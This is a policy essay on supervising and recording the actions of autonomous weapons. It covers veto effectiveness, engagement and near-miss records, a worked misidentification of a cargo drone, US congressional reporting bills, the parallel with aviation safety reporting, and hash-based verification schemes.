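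A veto can also do harm by stopping the right attacks. In the earlier radar example, a machine that fires after three independent alarms engages about 97 hostile tracks and 0.1 harmless ones out of 100,000. A wrong engagement is 99 times as bad as a missed threat. Suppose a supervisor vetoes half of the wrong engagements and 5% of the right ones. The vetoes prevent as much harm as about 4.9 missed threats would do, but they also cause about 4.9 missed threats, so the supervisor provides no net benefit. If the machine fired after only two alarms, the same supervisor would prevent about 5 wrong engagements, which would do as much harm as roughly 490 missed threats, while causing about 5 missed threats.

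A supervisor is therefore most useful when the machine's evidence is weak. As with the Patriot crews, a longer veto window helps only if people can use the time to check a source the machine doesn't have, such as a flight schedule or another camera.

Before anyone relies on a veto, testers should measure how often supervisors stop wrong engagements, how often they stop right ones, and how long each takes. To be about 95% confident that supervisors miss fewer than 1 in 10 wrong engagements, testers would need to stage 30 and see all of them stopped in time. Under Schiff's bill, tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "must" would make the veto more reliable than setting a fixed number of seconds would, because a supervisor who fails the test with 5 seconds might also fail it with 20.

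## Recording and reporting what the machine did

Before a weapon goes into service, exercises with staged mistakes can show how well its supervisors perform. After that, an armed force learns mainly from what the weapon and its crew record. Investigators could establish that Iran Air Flight 655 had been climbing because USS Vincennes kept data tapes. A drone that destroys itself on its target leaves no such record unless its data is saved elsewhere.

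### Four reports for four readers

People who call for a weapon to "report what it did" may mean any of four kinds of report, each with its own reader and deadline. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Report | Reader | Deadline | Question it should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live status | The operator | About a second, while a veto is still possible | Are the data good enough to act on? |
| Engagement record | The commander and investigators | Saved at once, completed when the result is known | What did the machine and the people do, and under which permission? |
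| Incident or near-miss report | Safety staff and other units with the same weapon | Within hours if the fault could recur | Should anyone else stop using it? |
| Summary | Legislators or other states | Every 6 or 12 months | Is the armed force keeping to its rules? |

Senator Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4697, would require the live status to cover "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". A confidence score alone doesn't do that. If the display shows 97% and the threshold is 99%, the operator can't tell whether the object is ambiguous or the camera is covered in salt. "Insufficient: camera blocked" is more useful because the operator then knows to try another sensor. An operator with 9 seconds can't read much more than that, so the details belong in the engagement record.

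A tired operator may take the word "sufficient" to mean that the machine is right, but it means only that the data passed the test people had set. The Patriot crews in Iraq might well have seen "sufficient" next to a friendly aircraft that the software had labelled a missile.

Using one document for all four purposes would make it worse at each. A full engagement record is too long for an operator to use and reveals too much to publish. If every near-miss report went straight into a disciplinary file, crews would soon stop writing them.

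### One engagement, field by field

Suppose an automatic missile battery protects a base, and an operator can veto each engagement. As in the earlier radar example, it fires when a track is more than 99% likely to be hostile, which takes three independent alarms. One night it destroys a friendly cargo drone. The battery's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
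| Sensor inputs | Battery's radar: alarm, measured at 02:14:03.20. Infrared camera: alarm, measured at 02:14:04.75. Second radar, by data link: alarm, measured at 02:14:03.20. Raw data saved. | To see what the machine had to go on and how old it was |
| Confidence | 99.9% hostile | To compare the machine's estimate with the truth |
| Threshold in force | Above 99%, assuming that 1 track in 1,000 is hostile; approved by the base commander | To find out whether somebody had changed the standard |
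| Permission state | Track only until 02:14:06, then fire unless vetoed | To see when the machine gained permission, and what triggered it |
| Software version | 4.2, in use since the previous afternoon | To repeat the decision with the same software |
| Human actions | Alert on screen at 02:14:06; operator opened the track's details at 02:14:09; no veto | To judge what the operator could have known and done |
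| Outcome | Fired at 02:14:12; object destroyed; wreckage identified at 06:30 as a friendly cargo drone | To tell a correct engagement from a wrong one |

The reviewer first compares the machine's confidence with the threshold. If the confidence was 99.9%, the machine followed its rule, so the fault must lie in the rule or in the confidence figure.

The sensor inputs suggest that the probability figure was wrong. Both radar readings in the saved data have the same range and bearing, and their times match to a hundredth of a second. Two radars several kilometres apart would not measure the same range and bearing to one aircraft. The "second radar" reading was the battery's own, sent back over the data link, and the software counted it as new evidence. With only two real alarms, the probability was about 91%, and the battery should have held fire.

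The reviewer then runs the saved data through the previous software, version 4.1, which recognises the duplicate and holds fire at 91%, whereas version 4.2 again reports 99.9%. The fault therefore came from the update, and every battery that has installed it needs a warning that morning.

Human actions matter too. The operator opened the details 3 seconds before the battery fired and saw three sources that appeared to agree. A display that showed where each reading came from might help the next operator, but disciplining this one would fix nothing.

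A different entry in one field would change the reviewer's conclusion. If the threshold had been 90%, the battery would have been allowed to fire even on the correct figure of 91%, and the reviewer would need to ask who had set it so low. If the commander had ordered automatic fire turned off that evening, the permission state would show that the order never reached the software.

The machine can't complete the outcome field by itself. Software that entered "target destroyed" after every hit would record the hit on the cargo drone as a success. People must be able to correct the entry later, and to enter "unknown" when nobody ever finds out what the weapon hit.

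### Why decisions not to fire belong in the record

If the battery recorded only its engagements, nobody could work out how many attackers it had let through. In the radar example, 100 of every 100,000 tracks are hostile, and a machine that fires on three alarms engages about 97 of them. The three it misses would not appear in that record, so the weapon would look almost perfect.

Decisions to hold fire also reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. In a million tracks, the machine makes about one wrong engagement and has about 99 near misses, in which a harmless track sets off the first two alarms but not the third. If a new type of civilian drone doubled both figures, nobody could draw a conclusion from two wrong engagements instead of one, but a rise from 99 near misses to 198 would be obvious. A unit that assessed 50,000 tracks a month would probably start to notice the rise within a few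 months.

Records of held fire would also show how often crews and computers correctly decide not to shoot, which accident investigations rarely do. If a supervisor stops an engagement, somebody should record the veto and later establish whether the target was really harmless.

Senator Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4682, would require units to report any case in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". Units would have to report a wrong target even if an operator vetoed it, but they might not have to report a real missile that the machine dismissed as harmless, unless the Pentagon treated that as a malfunction or a safety event.

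### What Congress already receives

Three earlier defence acts already require the Pentagon to tell Congress about autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace how the duties built up:

- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons for it.
- The 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver from the senior review.
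- The 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex. It must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the Pentagon expects it to last.

If the Pentagon met the White House's deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating the directive, the first of these duties required a briefing to the defence committees by 3 October. The public may not have heard about the briefing.

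The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives a review, but not when the waiver lasts longer than expected. If the Pentagon waived the review of a drone for six months and then kept the drone in use for three years, it wouldn't have to send a second notice. Basumallik and colleagues warn that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the yearly reports either. They suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. This small amendment would make it much harder for an emergency exception to become permanent unnoticed.

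All three duties concern the rules and the permission to field a weapon, not how it behaves afterwards. None of them would require a notice if a weapon with a valid approval repeatedly attacked the wrong target.

### What the 2026 bills would add

Kelly's and Schiff's bills would both require records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* included a subcommittee's draft reporting programme for all of the Pentagon's AI.

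| | Kelly, S. 4682 | Schiff, S. 4697 | House subcommittee draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement record | Required "to the maximum extent practicable" | Required, with the accountable commander's name; some fast defences exempt | Gives analysts access to logs but doesn't require weapons to create them |
| Who runs the incident repository | The defense secretary | The director of operational test and evaluation | An official the secretary chooses |
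| Near misses | Included | Not mentioned | Included if significant harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Protection for people who report | Operators may report "without fear of reprisal" | Anonymous and confidential channels, except for significant misconduct | No retaliation for a report in good faith, including one from a contractor |
| What Congress receives | Reports and classified briefings every six months | Reports every six months, with a detailed account of critical incidents | An unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031 |

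Neither Senate bill lists the confidence, the threshold in force or the software version. "Decision logic" could cover all three, but a manufacturer might argue that a general description of the algorithm is enough. In the cargo drone case, a reviewer with only a general description would probably never have found the duplicate reading. Congress could avoid the argument by naming all three items in the bill.

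Schiff's bill requires naming a "designated commander", which it defines as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. That could be an admiral who has never seen the threshold, so a useful record would also name the officer who approved the settings and the operator on duty.

His exemption for time-critical defences is a bigger weakness because it removes the duties to keep engagement records and to give the operator live status. The incident repository is in another part of the bill, so its staff would still collect reports about these systems, but the systems might have saved no data to explain what went wrong. The exemption doesn't apply if death or serious injury is reasonably foreseeable, so a Patriot battery operating among many friendly aircraft should still have to keep records. But if an aircraft appears unexpectedly, it is too late for a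 battery's crew to start recording. Recording takes no time away from the engagement, so fast defences don't need an exemption from it, even if they need one from human approval.

But Schiff's bill is strict about weapons already in service. The Pentagon would have to review them within 180 days of the law taking effect, and stop using any that it could not attest met the requirements, including the one on records. Confusingly, the bill also asks for a justification of any "continued use" while engineers fix the problem.

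The House Armed Services Committee draft has the strongest requirements for what happens after a report. If a fault needed a department-wide response, officials would have to write a plan to correct it and confirm that the fixes were in place "before continued operational use". The repository in Kelly's bill would spread lessons, but the bill doesn't require anyone to fix a fault before using the weapon again.

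The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act includes a plan for "a centralized incident reporting repository", quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The Arms Control Association notes that the repository would cover near misses. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomes the repository and criticises the House bill for failing to strengthen human oversight. On incident reporting, however, the House subcommittee's draft was at least as detailed as Kelly's bill. It is unclear whether either version survived in the final act.

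### The comparison with aviation

Kelly would have the Pentagon model its repository on aviation safety reporting "to the extent practicable". The American system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

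The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which neither regulates airlines nor employs their crews. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns, send out alerts and publish many of the reports. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, pays for the system but can't use a report to punish its sender unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days.

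These reports show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many people didn't file one. Aviation therefore also has other sources. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes.

The military lacks several of the conditions that make this work. Drone operators report mistakes within the organisation that decides on their promotions and punishments. Kelly's repository would belong to the defense secretary. Schiff's choice, the test director, is more independent of weapons programmes but still works for the Pentagon. Kelly's protection covers an operator's concerns about reliability and controls, but it doesn't clearly cover an operator who admits missing the chance to veto. The House draft would forbid punishment "on the basis of that report alone", so the military could still punish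 the same person using the weapon's log.

Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain, but a military unit may never learn what it hit. Publishing hazards is also riskier for the military. When NASA publishes one, every airline becomes safer, but if the Pentagon disclosed that a certain paint pattern confuses its classifier, the enemy would start using that pattern.

Near-miss reporting would transfer best. No one has died, so there is less reason to prosecute anyone, and safety staff can warn other units without publishing the warning. When a wrong engagement kills people, a promise not to punish could shield a war crime. The US Air Force already deals with this problem after serious crashes by using two boards. One looks for causes and can promise witnesses confidentiality, while the other collects evidence for legal and public use. The Pentagon could do the same for autonomous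 weapons, with both boards working from the same engagement record.

### Showing other states that a person decided

A government might keep excellent records and still have trouble convincing an enemy or a neutral state that a person chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann propose inspecting records after a suspicious attack and sketch how this might work.

The operator's console would save what the operator saw, the commands they gave and a video of their hands on the controls. It would also save identity codes for the operator and commander, perhaps from physical keys that each must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work. The state would keep all these records.

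When the command to attack is given, a "glass box" on the console would calculate a hash of the record and store it with the time. The box's hardware and software would be open to everyone. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if even one bit of the file changes, and nobody can work backwards from it to the contents. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes, which would look like "strings of gibberish" to a thief.

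A second box, on the weapon, would record the time of firing and receive the hash from the console. If the console recorded the command at 10:00:00, that command could have caused a shot at 10:00:02 but not one at 09:59:58. After a suspicious attack, the treaty organisation could ask the state for the saved record and check it against the hash, so the state could not edit the video first without being detected.

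The hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it. If a state staged the video beforehand, the hash would still be valid. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. Proving that the person thought about it is harder still, because a video of a finger pressing a button looks the same whether the operator studied the target or approved whatever the machine proposed.

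The scheme also has trouble with lost links and single-use weapons. If a person selects a bridge and jamming then cuts the link, the weapon may never receive the code, and a lawful attack would look suspicious. A munition that explodes destroys its own box, leaving only the one on the console. The scheme also depends on states registering their weapons and admitting inspectors, which is unlikely to happen soon while there is no treaty. Gubrud and Altmann themselves call the design a conceptual sketch.

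A government could use part of the idea without waiting for a treaty. Before a mission, it could give an auditor a hash of the threshold, the engagement envelope and the software version. If the weapon later hit a school, nobody could rewrite the limits to make the attack look permitted without being detected. This would suit decisions that people delegate in advance, because nobody gives a command at the moment of firing that could be filmed.

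### Secrecy, volume and lost records

A public summary could leave out the thresholds and sensor data, which there is good reason to keep secret. It could still give the number of engagements, the number known to be wrong, the number with unknown outcomes and the corrections made. Kelly's briefings on incidents would be classified, whereas the House draft would require an unclassified report with an optional classified annex. The House approach is better because officials would have to justify each secret instead of keeping everything secret by default.

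A ship or base can store this much data. If a short record takes 10 kilobytes, 50,000 tracks a month need only half a gigabyte. Adding 30 seconds of video to each, at 5 megabits a second, brings the total to nearly a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive but is too much to send over a jammed radio link. The unit could keep the short record of every track and the full data for engagements, vetoes and near misses. It should also keep the full data on all other tracks for a few days, because a missile might set off no alarm and the crew might realise they had missed it only after it hit something.

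Self-reporting is harder to fix, since the armed service that owns the weapon has reasons to describe a wrong engagement as a success or not to report it. Automatic records help, and auditors can check them against something the unit must count anyway, such as missiles. If a battery used 40 missiles and has 37 engagement records, somebody has to explain the other three. This check would find missing records but not records that misstate the outcome. To find those, auditors need evidence from outside the unit, such as satellite images or reports from aid organisations.

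Small drones are the hardest case because the record may be destroyed with the weapon. The unit can save the threshold, software version, envelope and commander's name before launch. If the drone still has a link, it can send a 10-kilobyte summary before impact, which takes less than a second at 100 kilobits a second. If the link is jammed, the last sensor readings and the machine's confidence are probably lost. Drones that held fire can return with their data but those that attacked can't, so the recovered records alone would make the weapon look more cautious than it was. Analysts should therefore count every launch, including those with no data.

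Even a complete log may not explain why a learned classifier mistook a bus for a military truck. It can show that the score was 99.4%, but the reasons are spread across millions of numbers inside the network. *Autonomous Systems*, a collection Williams and Scharre edited for NATO, includes a chapter by Tom Keeley on "decisional forensics", which means auditing and tracing a system's internal algorithms. Keeley runs a company that develops decision-making software, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Tracing works well when engineers wrote the rules, because a reviewer can follow them one by one, but a learned network has no such list of rules.

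The reviewer can still experiment if the record includes the original images and the exact software. Engineers can blank out the road behind the bus, change the shadows or remove the luggage from its roof, and rerun the classifier after each change. If the score drops from 99.4% to 30% without the luggage, the luggage probably misled it, and they can test whether other buses with luggage cause the same mistake. They might never fully understand the network, but they would know enough to suspend its permission to attack on roads that buses use.
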